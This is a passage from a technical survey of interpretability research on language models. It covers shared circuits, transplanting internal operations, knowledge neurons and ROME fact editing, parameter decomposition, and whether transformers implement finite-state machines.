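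Rare and common words go through the same copying mechanism, as expected, since induction doesn't depend on what the words mean. More importantly, the number of shared connections is a poor guide to whether two circuits can do the same thing, as Rai and colleagues also found. In Pythia-1.4b, the connections common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of only about 12% by themselves, but restoring every outgoing connection of the same components raised this by 85 points. Keeping whole heads can therefore make a circuit look much more complete than it is.

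### One internal state for several questions

Researchers can test whether several later computations use the same internal state, instead of comparing components. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, saved a model's state after it had read some information but before it saw a question, then continued from that state with many different questions. This can distinguish states that look the same at first. For example, two simple programs might currently store the same number but give different results after the next instruction.

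The researchers then fitted four kinds of compressed code to these states. A "shared" code is the same for every question, a "local" code is different for each kind of operation, and the other two mix these with a code spread over many components. They scored each by its description length, which counts the complexity of the code and its errors in predicting the model's responses. The shared code had the lowest score in both models they studied in detail, beating the next best by 0.216 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.294 in Llama-3-8B (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits).

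That advantage comes almost entirely from simplicity, since the shared code has one component and the local code has six. None of the four codes was very accurate, and their average errors were nearly the same, at 0.33 to 0.35 on a measure that can't exceed 1. The interventions are more persuasive. Blocking the paths associated with the shared code removed 75% of the effect of changing the state, compared with 15% for similar control paths.

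Ma and colleagues also tested the method on 16 small transformers whose structure they knew, and it identified 14 correctly. It wrongly found a shared code in one of the 12 that did not have one, a false positive rate of 8.3%, which is above the 5% they had set as acceptable. Twelve networks are too few to estimate this rate reliably.

### Moving a choice from one table to another

Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, went further and tried to take operations out of one task and run them in another. They began with tables of people, where each record listed a name, job, city and other fields. To answer a question, the model has to select a record and then load one field from it, operations the researchers call SELECT and LOAD.

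In one run, which we can call the donor, the model selects Alice and loads her job, "doctor". In a second run, the recipient, the table has different contents and the question is about Bob's city. The researchers copied the donor's internal state, taken just after SELECT, into the recipient and let the model continue. The answer reveals what the copied state contained:

| Answer | Where it comes from | What the state contained |
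|---|---|---|
| doctor | Alice's job in the donor's table | the final answer |
| lawyer | Alice's job in the recipient's table | a record and a field |
| Lima | Alice's city in the recipient's table | only the choice of record |

Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B gave the "Lima" type of answer every time, and Llama-3.1-8B gave it 83% of the time. None ever used the donor's field. So the state specifies which record to read, and the recipient supplies the field and looks up the value in its own table. The state also contains more than a name. When two records had the same name, the state identified the right one 91% of the time in Qwen and 96% in Gemma, whereas the name alone would be right about half the time.

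LOAD also worked for different kinds of information. The researchers used questions about birth city, former job, age and weekly hours to fit a rule for how LOAD changes Qwen's internal state. They then used the rule to predict the state for other fields and inserted the prediction into Qwen. It answered correctly 75% of the time for current city, 60% for current job and 93% for commuting time, while no control exceeded 20%.

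### Recognizing an operation by what it does

Nobody knows the true list of operations in Qwen, so Chen and colleagues also tested their method on transformers compiled from written programs. These contained 12 instances of six operations, such as reversing a sequence or shifting it by two places. Some instances of the same operation used different components. The researchers compared all 66 pairs of instances and counted a pair as the same operation if one rule could predict both instances as well as two separate rules could.

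This method was right about all 66 pairs, while judging by the overlap in attention heads was right about only 33. Always answering "different" would have been more accurate than using head overlap. Three of the operations appeared only once, so at most 12 of the pairs could be matches, and "different" would have been right at least 54 times. Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones, so a perfect score here doesn't mean the method would be as reliable in a language model.

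An operation could also work on a state that researchers insert but play no part in the model's normal behavior. To test for this, Chen and colleagues built pairs of compiled transformers that behaved identically. In one, later steps read the state under study, and in the other they read a duplicate. Changing the state changed the result in all 64 cases in the first and in none in the second. In Qwen and Gemma, they swapped only the small part of the activations that their method uses between two prompts with different answers. This switched the answer 89% to 99% of the time, whereas swapping everything else switched it less than 1% of the time. The models therefore seem to depend on these states in normal use.

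### Linking operations from separate tasks

The most ambitious experiment joined three operations (LOAD, ADD and COMPARE) that the researchers had found on separate tasks. Copying one operation's output state directly into another failed every time, because each operation represented its numbers differently. The researchers therefore fitted two kinds of translator. One reads the result from an operation's output, and the other writes a value in the form an operation takes as input. They fitted each translator on its own operation's task and then left it unchanged.

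The new task was to load a sensor's reading, add a correction and compare the total with a threshold. No part of the chain had been fitted to this task.

| Method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Three linked operations | 81% | 81% |
| COMPARE given the correct state (the "oracle") | 90% | 80% |
| Direct answer in one pass | 33% | 32% |
| Separate steps, with results passed on as text | 100% | 81% |
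| Chain of thought | 100% | 100% |

The chain used the intermediate values. When the researchers made LOAD read a different sensor, Qwen's final answer matched the new reading 99% of the time.

The values it passed on were only approximate, though. Qwen got every question right when the total was above or below the threshold, but only 42% when the two were equal. This is because a small error rarely changes which of two numbers is larger but can make equal numbers unequal. In longer chains, each step returned the exact value 86% to 94% of the time. If errors were independent and each step was exact 90% of the time, the total would be exact after eight additions only about 43% of the time. Yet the longest chain, with ten operations, was right 85% of the time when the numbers differed.

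The experiment shows that researchers can separate these operations and run them in a new order, but not that Qwen assembles programs this way itself. The researchers supplied the translators, ran each operation separately and put its result in the right place. Qwen could write the correct plan for four variants of the sensor task, but an external program had to carry it out. When Qwen had to do everything in one pass, it answered correctly only a third of the time.

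The prompts were also highly structured, and the researchers chose tasks that isolate simple operations with clear inputs and outputs. Retrieving a field from a table is much easier to define than judging whether an argument is convincing, and most of what a language model does may have no operations comparable to LOAD or COMPARE.

### Whether reuse requires localisation

A circuit can serve several tasks even if it is large. The network that computed the AND of every pair of inputs used all its neurons for every answer, and later layers could have used any of those answers for several purposes. Localisation also doesn't guarantee reuse, since the network that learned addition twice had two separate adders.

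Reuse requires a common format, so that different tasks can supply inputs the circuit can read and use its outputs. This format may be easier to localise than the circuit itself. Chen and colleagues could change which record Qwen read by changing a small part of its activations. They also traced LOAD to layers 34 to 42 for both numbers and text, but did not identify which heads or neurons perform it.

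They define an operation only by what it does, so two separate copies of LOAD would count as one operation. Whether tasks share one copy or use separate ones matters for a library of circuits, because a single copy takes up less room and damaging it should affect every task that uses it. Researchers could settle the question with the test that exposed the two adders, by removing the weights that Qwen needs to load jobs and checking whether it can still load ages.

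## Finding and editing mechanisms in the weights

Researchers have to find the weights for an operation before they can remove them. With most of the methods so far, they look for mechanisms in activations, which change with every prompt, but the mechanisms are in the weights. Early attempts to find mechanisms in the weights focused on single facts, because a researcher can edit the weights and see whether the fact changes.

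### Four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in sentences. They scored its 36,864 MLP neurons by how much each contributed to the right answer on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each fact, they used several differently worded prompts and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them, which should exclude neurons that respond to the wording.

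This left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, and facts of different types shared almost none. However, the researchers partly chose the 4.1 figure, since they adjusted their cut-off until the average fell between two and five.

These neurons affect the model's recall of a fact but don't contain all of it. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. To change a fact, the researchers subtracted the old answer's vector from the neurons' output weights and added a multiple of the new answer's vector. This made the new answer the model's first choice 34% of the time, compared with never when they edited random neurons.

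Erasing one type of fact had much less effect on other types. Dai and colleagues zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that they had identified most often for facts about birthplaces. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose by 107% on birthplaces and by 1% on other types of fact. When they did the same for places of work, the increases were 141% and 10%.

### Rewriting a fact in one layer

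In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for facts in whole layers instead. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the model less likely to predict "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run to see how much of the lost probability came back.

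Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that position, MLP blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

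To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the typical pattern of neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle". The researchers search for a value v that makes the model say "Paris" instead of "Seattle" without changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be. They then change the matrix to

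W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C describes which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The effect on other keys depends on how much they overlap with k. If C were the identity matrix and all keys had length 1, a key at right angles to k would be unaffected, and one whose dot product with k was 0.1 would receive a tenth of the change. C steers the change away from directions that many other keys use. Side effects are therefore a kind of interference, and a model that stores many facts in overlapping directions will be harder to edit cleanly.

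On one standard test, a model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. On a harder set of false statements, ROME was the only method Meng and colleagues tried that both carried the edit over to other wordings and left facts about other subjects unchanged. These results seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts.

### Why tracing doesn't show where to edit

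In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found evidence against this by editing 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Edits did not generally work better in the layers where tracing located the fact. Editing the early-to-middle layers, as researchers usually do, worked even for many facts that tracing placed elsewhere. In most layers, there was almost no correlation between the strength of a fact's tracing effect and how well the edit worked. In layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit.

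The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing had little left to explain partly because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. But tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation for other editing methods and tasks either, including erasing a fact, where one would expect the fact's location to matter most. It was no better at predicting whether an edit about Paris would leave facts about Marseille unchanged.

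Both findings can be true because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose layers 15 to 18 each add 2 to the score for "Seattle", for a total of 8. An edit to layer 6 that adds 12 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, even though layers 15 to 18 still store the fact and layer 6 never did. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. But Hase and colleagues note that this interchangeability would be surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly.

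A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of localisation. It shows that a change in one place can control the answer, but the model may normally compute the answer elsewhere. Causal tracing may still correctly identify where a model carries the information, and it helped Meng and colleagues choose the best token at which to edit.

### Pruning a model down to one skill

A more demanding test of whether a skill has its own place in a network is to delete everything else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, first tried this on small networks that had learned two unrelated skills. Each skill was to determine whether the number of 1s among nine particular digits was odd. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, then briefly retrained the network on that skill alone.

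Even after pruning had removed as many neurons as it could without destroying the first skill, the network often retained some of the second, so the two skills evidently shared neurons. The amount of sharing varied with the network's random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the second skill completely. Michaud and colleagues also separated the skills deliberately by training a network further on the first skill, with a penalty that pushed all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. This permanently removed the second skill.

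They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B to predict only Python code. Removing the neurons with the lowest attribution scores raised the loss quickly, but a little retraining on Python brought it back down. Removing random parts of the model worked about as well after the same retraining. If the model had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, removing the neurons least important to Python should have worked much better than removing parts at random.

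This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that a model's most important neurons differ by domain. But they measured the damage immediately, whereas retraining gives a model a chance to repair it. Python files also contain English comments, numbers and names, so predicting them requires many general skills. Michaud and colleagues didn't test what the pruned models could do outside Python, and they acknowledge that a better pruning method might separate the skills.

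A narrow skill can also depend on broader training. In another experiment, the task was to determine whether the number of 1s among 16 digits was odd. None of 40 networks trained only on this task learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training data also included the same task for each of four groups of four digits, 27 of 40 succeeded. The first layer probably solves the four small problems and the second combines the answers, but this can't be the whole explanation, because networks with only one hidden layer also benefited from the easier examples. If skills build on each other in this way, a circuit for the harder skill includes circuits for the easier ones, and nobody could extract it without them.

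### Splitting the weights into pieces

The sharing of neurons might also mean that neurons are the wrong units. Parameter decomposition looks for better ones by splitting the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, which writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + leftover

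Each term is a rank-one matrix that takes the dot product of its input with one direction, v, and outputs that multiple of another direction, u. A matrix can be split into more terms than it has rows or columns, so the terms can represent mechanisms in superposition.

Training imposes several requirements. First, the pieces must add up to the original matrix. The leftover term covers any difference, but a penalty keeps it small, and the model has to work without it.

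Second, the model should need few pieces on any one input. A separate network reads the model's activations and gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every token. A penalty on importance pushes most of these values to zero.

Third, it must be possible to remove the pieces that the model doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, with hardly any change in the model's predictions. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones along with the most damaging ones that a second optimization process, called an adversary, can find.

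Finally, each piece should be simple. Limiting pieces to rank one helps, but a rank-one piece could still do two unrelated jobs. Penalizing pieces that are needed very often makes the method more likely to split them.

### Removing one piece instead of two

To see why the third requirement is so strict, suppose a model gives the right answer a score of 2. Piece A contributes 5, piece B contributes −5, and the other pieces together contribute 2.

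| Pieces removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A and B | 2 |
| Only A | −3 |
| Only B | 7 |

If researchers removed both pieces, A and B, at once, they would conclude that the model needs neither. In the worst-case test, they would remove only one, see the score change, and count both as needed. Both are part of the computation, so anyone who edited A on the assumption that it was idle would get unexpected results.

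The stricter test also rules out imaginary circuits. Someone could invent one piece for each text in the training data, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text, and add a final piece so that they all sum to the original weights. Keeping only the matching piece would give the right output on each text, so the model would seem to be made of extremely specific circuits that in fact have nothing to do with how it works. This decomposition would fail the stricter test because switching on a few of the supposedly unneeded pieces would ruin the output.

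But the test can also be too strict, particularly for a network with packed circuits. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add noise of either 0.001 or −0.001 to an output. The noise mostly cancels and typically totals about 0.1. An adversary that removed only the negative contributions would leave a total of about 5. On another input the signs would be different, and the same removals would do little harm. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of texts.

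### How well the pieces reproduce a model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 possible pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, the model needed 205 pieces at each token, or 2.1% of those in use. The table shows the model's loss with different sets of pieces.

| Pieces present | Loss |
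|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces, without the leftover term | 2.72 |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so 205 pieces per token leave out much of what it learned. The loss is lower when random amounts of the other pieces are present, which suggests that some of the "unneeded" pieces improve the model's predictions.

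The decomposition also passes the worst-case test only against a weak adversary. The researchers measured how far the adversary could move the model's predictions, using KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions don't change. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces changes the predictions enormously. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect complete robustness, for the reason given above, but they think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

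The pieces gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting units. However, the researchers had trained the pieces to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer. When they trained both on the final output, the pieces no longer had a clear advantage, although they were more robust to changes in the testing method. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, judged by how well a language model could spot the one text out of five on which a piece or feature was not active. This comparison left out pieces with an importance below 0.1.

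A clearer advantage is that the method seems to avoid feature splitting. Between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces stayed in use as the number available varied from half the original to four times as many (under a slightly different definition of "in use"). Transcoders used nearly all their features, however many they had. If the method did split one mechanism into several narrow pieces, the worst-case test would sometimes switch them all on together, and their combined output would be too large.

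This makes the number of pieces more informative about the model than the number of transcoder features. Even counting those in attention, there are fewer pieces than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons. That doesn't suggest a huge number of independent circuits, at least in a model this small. But one circuit can combine many pieces, so there could be more circuits than pieces. The count may also be too low, because some pieces still appeared to do two unrelated jobs.

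Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had trouble with the method in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, where they used it to replace single matrices in GPT-2 Small and three Qwen2.5 models. The results weren't close enough to the original models to compare circuits fairly, so they changed the training objective to reproduce the output of the replaced matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues do warn that several settings need careful tuning for each new model.

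Yan and colleagues propose a simpler method, which approximates each matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit then reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs. With less than 1% of the data, it matched the accuracy of methods that train a replacement, and its circuits needed fewer connections. It also worked on a matrix from a 27-billion-parameter model. However, they tested whether a circuit was sufficient by setting all the other units to their averages at once, which is the weaker kind of test and could miss pairs like A and B.

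The computation required is another obstacle to using adversarial decomposition on large models. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that assigns importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps explain.

### Attention that spans several heads

In the four-layer model, the pieces of the query and key matrices typically span several attention heads in a layer, whereas most circuit research treats each head as a single unit.

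Attention to the previous token is an example. One head in the second layer looks like a standard previous-token head and puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But this behavior depends mainly on one query piece and one key piece, which are both needed on more than 96% of tokens and also have substantial weights in other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece in the layer had no visible effect. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from those tokens, so using several heads may let the layer copy more information than one head could.

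The same query piece also works with a second key piece, which is needed on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention back to the last boundary in the text. A single head therefore takes part in several behaviors, each of which uses several heads. This could help explain why Li and Subramani found so little specificity in whole heads.

Some pieces have a narrower role. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "it is" or "there seems". Two key pieces respond to those earlier words. Together, these pieces are close to a concept-specific circuit that runs only on relevant inputs, but they sometimes mistakenly link a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

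### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for all the pieces involved in particular predictions by pruning the model in two ways. The simpler method kept the fewest pieces that could make the prediction with everything else removed. The stricter method also required the prediction to hold when random or adversarial combinations of the other pieces were present.

| Prompt | Prediction | Probability in the original model | Pieces after simple pruning | Pieces after strict pruning |
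|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The princess lost" | "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 150 |
| "The prince lost" | "his" | 0.512 | 6 | 160 |
| `< u , v` | `>` | 0.547 | 14 | 158 |

The six pieces for "princess" form two paths that are easy to understand. In one, the first MLP block detects that the word is female, and attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost". In the other, an MLP block detects the verb and raises the scores of pronouns. Removing the last piece of the first path from the full model changed its top prediction to "his", which is good evidence that this path matters.

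With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" was 0.895, much higher than in the full model. The pieces also worked for "The lady lost", and by the usual standard they would be an excellent circuit. But when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to switch on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce the answer but not to suppress the alternatives that the rest of the model would support. The 150-piece circuit held up much better, with a probability of 0.443.

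Many published circuits come from something like simple pruning, so they may leave out most of the computation. But the true number of pieces for this prompt could be below 150. An adversary that works on a single prompt can exploit noise that happens to be harmful there, and strict pruning may have kept some pieces only because they protect against this.

Comparing the prompts gives some evidence that the model reuses pieces. Of the 150 pieces for "princess", 95 also appeared at the same position in the circuit for "prince", including those that predict a pronoun after "lost". The pieces that carry gender differed, and those for "prince" were less tied to gender. When the researchers ran the "princess" prompt with only the six "prince" pieces, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore use male pronouns by default and override this when it detects a female subject.

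In the bracket circuit, second-layer attention carries forward the information that a bracket is open. This helps trigger a third-layer query that searches for the opening bracket, and later MLP pieces raise the probability of the matching closing bracket. When the researchers disabled the circuit's third-layer attention pieces, the model still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer select the right kind. The probability of `>` fell from 0.547 to 0.02, while that of `)` rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

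This example also shows that simple tests can mislead. When the researchers removed the second-layer attention pieces from the strict circuit, with everything outside it switched off, the probability of `>` stayed at almost 1. Removing the same pieces from the full model lowered it to 0.015.

Most pieces of the bracket circuit seem to specialize in closing brackets or similar marks, which is fairly good evidence of mechanisms devoted to one type of task. But the descriptions of individual pieces are based mainly on texts that activate them, and the researchers didn't measure how much removing the whole circuit would harm other tasks.

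### Changing one piece by hand

A piece with one narrow role should be easy to edit without side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found six pieces in the third MLP block that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the input direction of one piece and changed its output direction to favor the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

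The edit worked but had some side effects on other predictions. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a matrix, in this case with a penalty for changing other predictions. LoRA trained on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on text near emoticons, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on both kinds of text. The manual edit needed no examples of the new behavior, which could be useful when such data are hard to get. However, it required the decomposition, and the researchers had also used the emoticon piece to find LoRA's training examples.

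Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model had a few dedicated pieces. The edit shows that the piece distinguishes the start of an emoticon from an ordinary colon well enough for a researcher to change one without greatly affecting the other. But the problem that Hase and colleagues identified applies here too. A strong push towards "o" could override whatever the rest of the model computes, so the edit doesn't show that the piece originally determined which emoticon the model wrote.

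## Whether transformers contain discrete state machines

Under the strong claim, each concept circuit also works like a finite-state machine. Such a machine has a list of states, a starting state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. For example, a light with a push button has two states, "on" and "off". A push switches between them, and any other input leaves the state unchanged.

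Every transformer that reads texts of limited length is trivially a finite-state machine, because a computer stores each activation in a fixed number of bits. The claim is only interesting if the machine has few states. A transformer could fail to be such a machine in three ways. Its internal states could be graded, with many values between "on" and "off". It could reach the right state without updating one step at a time. Or a small state machine could describe the network's behavior on the inputs researchers tried, even though the network produces that behavior by another method.

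### Eight pushes in three rounds

Suppose the light is off and someone pushes the button eight times. A machine that follows the rule step by step needs eight updates, each of which depends on the one before. In a single pass, a transformer can make only a limited number of these updates, because each layer runs once and takes its input only from earlier layers. A network with 30 layers can make at most about 30 updates in a row, however long the text is.

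Each push applies the rule "swap on and off". A network can work faster by combining the rules for several pushes before it computes whether the light is on.

| Round | Rules to combine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eight pushes, in pairs | Four rules, each "no change" |
| 2 | Four rules, in pairs | Two rules, each "no change" |
| 3 | Two rules | One rule, "no change" |

Applying the last rule to "off" gives "off", and the process takes three rounds instead of eight. In a machine with more states, each rule is a small table that lists where every state leads, and two tables combine into a third. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of symbols, and ten rounds are enough for 1,024 symbols.

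Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the input. They proved that a transformer can use the pairing method to simulate any finite-state machine with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. For many machines, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length, although the layers may have to get wider. The light needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the pushes and the MLP block works out whether the total is odd or even.

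Which machines have such a fixed-depth shortcut depends on what they are made of. A theorem from the 1960s shows how to build every finite-state machine out of simpler ones, loosely as every whole number is a product of primes. If the parts are only counters and memory cells that can be overwritten, a fixed number of layers will do. A machine that keeps track of every possible shuffling of five objects has other parts, and it almost certainly has no fixed-depth shortcut of reasonable size. (A proof would require settling a major open question about the power of shallow circuits.)

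A network that uses a shortcut can therefore give all of a machine's outputs without going through its states in order. In the pairing method, the middle layers hold a rule for a stretch of the input, such as "these four pushes change nothing", rather than a state of the light.

### What training finds

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to follow 19 different machines for 100 symbols. For every machine, the best network got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences, even though so few layers cannot perform 100 updates in a row. Training was unstable, and these figures come from the best of 20 runs. The researchers did not try to establish in general which shortcuts the networks had learned.

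Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained or fine-tuned language models to give the order of a set of objects after a series of shuffles. The methods a model could use would differ in how many shuffles each layer covered. If a model applied one shuffle per layer, the fourth layer would contain the correct order for only about the first four shuffles. If it combined shuffles in pairs, the number covered would double with every layer, reaching about 16 by the fourth.

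Li, Guo and Andreas looked for these traces with activation patching and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. The models consistently used one of two methods. One closely resembles the pairing method. The other starts by checking whether the shuffles amount to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then uses pairing to choose among the rest. They found no evidence that any model applied the shuffles step by step.

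Chance largely determined which method a model learned, but an intermediate training task could push it towards one or the other. Two models can therefore give the same answers on ordinary tests and have different mechanisms, neither of which is the machine that generated the data. The difference matters in practice because the method with the quick check is sometimes much less reliable on long sequences.

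Shortcuts can also fail where a real state machine wouldn't. If a network decides whether the light is on by counting pushes, it has to classify each total as even or odd. In 100 random symbols, half of them pushes on average, the total is almost always between 35 and 65, so a sequence with 80 pushes gives the network a total it has never had to classify. A real switch avoids this problem because it doesn't keep a total. As this predicts, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the share of pushes moved away from the one in training, and also on longer sequences. An LSTM, an older kind of network that passes its state along from one symbol to the next, stayed perfect on both tests. The sparse model's bracket circuit, which averages brackets instead of counting them, has a similar weakness on long lists.

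### Machines extracted from small transformers

The most favorable evidence comes from very small networks. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on strings that simple finite state machines can generate, then tried to recover the machines. Their procedure builds a machine that matches a transformer's outputs on various strings. It then repeatedly searches for a string on which the machine and the transformer differ and uses it to correct the machine, stopping when it finds no more differences or runs out of time.

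In one task, the network had to predict which symbols could come next in strings such as "()()()", where brackets open and close but never nest. The state machine for this language has three states: no open bracket, one open bracket, and an error state for strings that have broken the rules. The extracted machine had only the first two. If a second bracket opens illegally, it stays in the one-open-bracket state and continues processing the string. This makes sense because the training data contained only legal strings, so the network never had to learn to handle illegal ones.

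On random strings about 100 symbols long, nearly all of them illegal, the extracted two-state machine agreed perfectly with the transformer (a score of 1.000). The machine that the researchers intended the network to learn scored 0.045. The extraction therefore revealed behavior that the network's designers hadn't built into it.

Adriaensen and Maene also looked for the states inside networks that they had trained to output the machine's current state. On four languages, the networks generalized well, and the final-layer activations for each state pointed in their own direction. But the final layer comes just before the output, so any network that succeeded at this task would have roughly the same arrangement there, however it worked out the answer.

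In these four languages, a few symbols are enough to determine the state. For instance, the state may depend only on the first symbol, or on whether a zero has occurred anywhere. The networks seem to find those symbols with attention, but the influence of any one symbol on the output is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the string. A network that has to detect a single zero before a run of ones will therefore fail if the run is long enough, whereas a finite-state machine would stay in the state it entered when it read the zero.

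Extraction can also produce the right machine from a network that doesn't implement it. One language consisted of strings with an odd number of ones, which can be tracked by the same two-state machine as the light switch. For two of the three networks trained on next-symbol prediction, the procedure returned the correct machine. Agreement between the machine and the networks scored 0.999 on strings of ten symbols but 0.928 on strings of 100, slightly worse than the 0.933 from always predicting that every symbol is allowed. In the networks trained to name the state, "odd" and "even" never had separate directions.

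### Machines that never go back

A network of fixed size that has to work on strings of any length is strictly limited in which machines it can follow. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that a transformer that stores numbers with fixed precision and has no information about position can follow exactly those machines that never return to a state after leaving it. This excludes the light, which returns to "off" at the second push.

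This is because attention in these transformers can only check whether something has occurred earlier, such as an *a*, or a *b* with an *a* somewhere before it. Once it has occurred, that fact stays true for the rest of the string, so a network that tracks a limited number of such facts can never return to a state it has left. This is compatible with the shortcuts for the light because Liu and colleagues allow a larger network for longer inputs, while Li and Cotterell require one network to handle every length.

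They tested the theory on 12 languages, training on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing on strings of 41 to 500. For all five languages within the theoretical limits, at least one of 15 training runs reached perfect accuracy. For the seven languages outside them, the best accuracy ranged from 52% to 90%. LSTMs reached 100% on all 12, so the training data were enough to learn the languages.

They then trained transformers to generate strings from three of the languages and examined the activations from all layers together. The networks were perfect on the two languages within the limits, and a linear classifier could separate the machine's states. The third language, RDP-1, is outside the limits. The best network still predicted a permitted symbol 98.3% of the time, but even a nonlinear classifier could not fully separate its activations for different states. A network can thus behave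 almost exactly like a finite-state machine without a distinct internal state for each of the machine's states.

The experiments match the theory strikingly well, but the exact limits depend on technical assumptions. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), transformers that add numbers the way computers normally do can follow some machines that return to earlier states. The proof also relies heavily on attention weights being rounded to zero, but the strings in the experiments were short enough for attention to cover every position without such rounding. Rounding therefore can't explain why the networks failed, and the reason may be that the right solution was hard to learn.

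### Carrying the state in text

A language model can make up for the lack of a loop by writing out each state. If it writes "on", it can read that word in its next pass, apply the next push and write "off". Each new token requires another pass through all the layers, so the number of possible updates grows with the length of the text. Liu and colleagues showed that this also helps with learning. When they trained transformers to write out each state and biased attention towards recent tokens, the networks remained perfectly accurate on unusual proportions of pushes and on longer sequences.

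*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that write out states in this way. One of the state machines had 60 states and 60 possible inputs, which makes 3,600 combinations of input and previous state, with exactly 60 leading to each state. In the network's last MLP block, the researchers could match 90% of the neurons to a single resulting state, and 15.5% of the neurons responded to exactly the 60 combinations that lead to their state. Two prompts activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different neurons if they didn't.

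This closely resembles the transition table of a finite-state machine, and it is better evidence of one than most. But in this task the next state is also the next token, and neurons that promote a token should respond to any input for which that token is the correct output. Some of this structure would therefore appear even if the network reached its answers in an unusual way.

The network also relies on the text to store the machine's current state, and its neurons perform only a single update. When the researchers replaced the most recent written state with a wrong one, the network's next state was correct only 1.7% of the time. After further training on text that contained such errors, accuracy rose to 89.6%. Probes suggested that the network had learned to recover the true state from its own activations at earlier positions.

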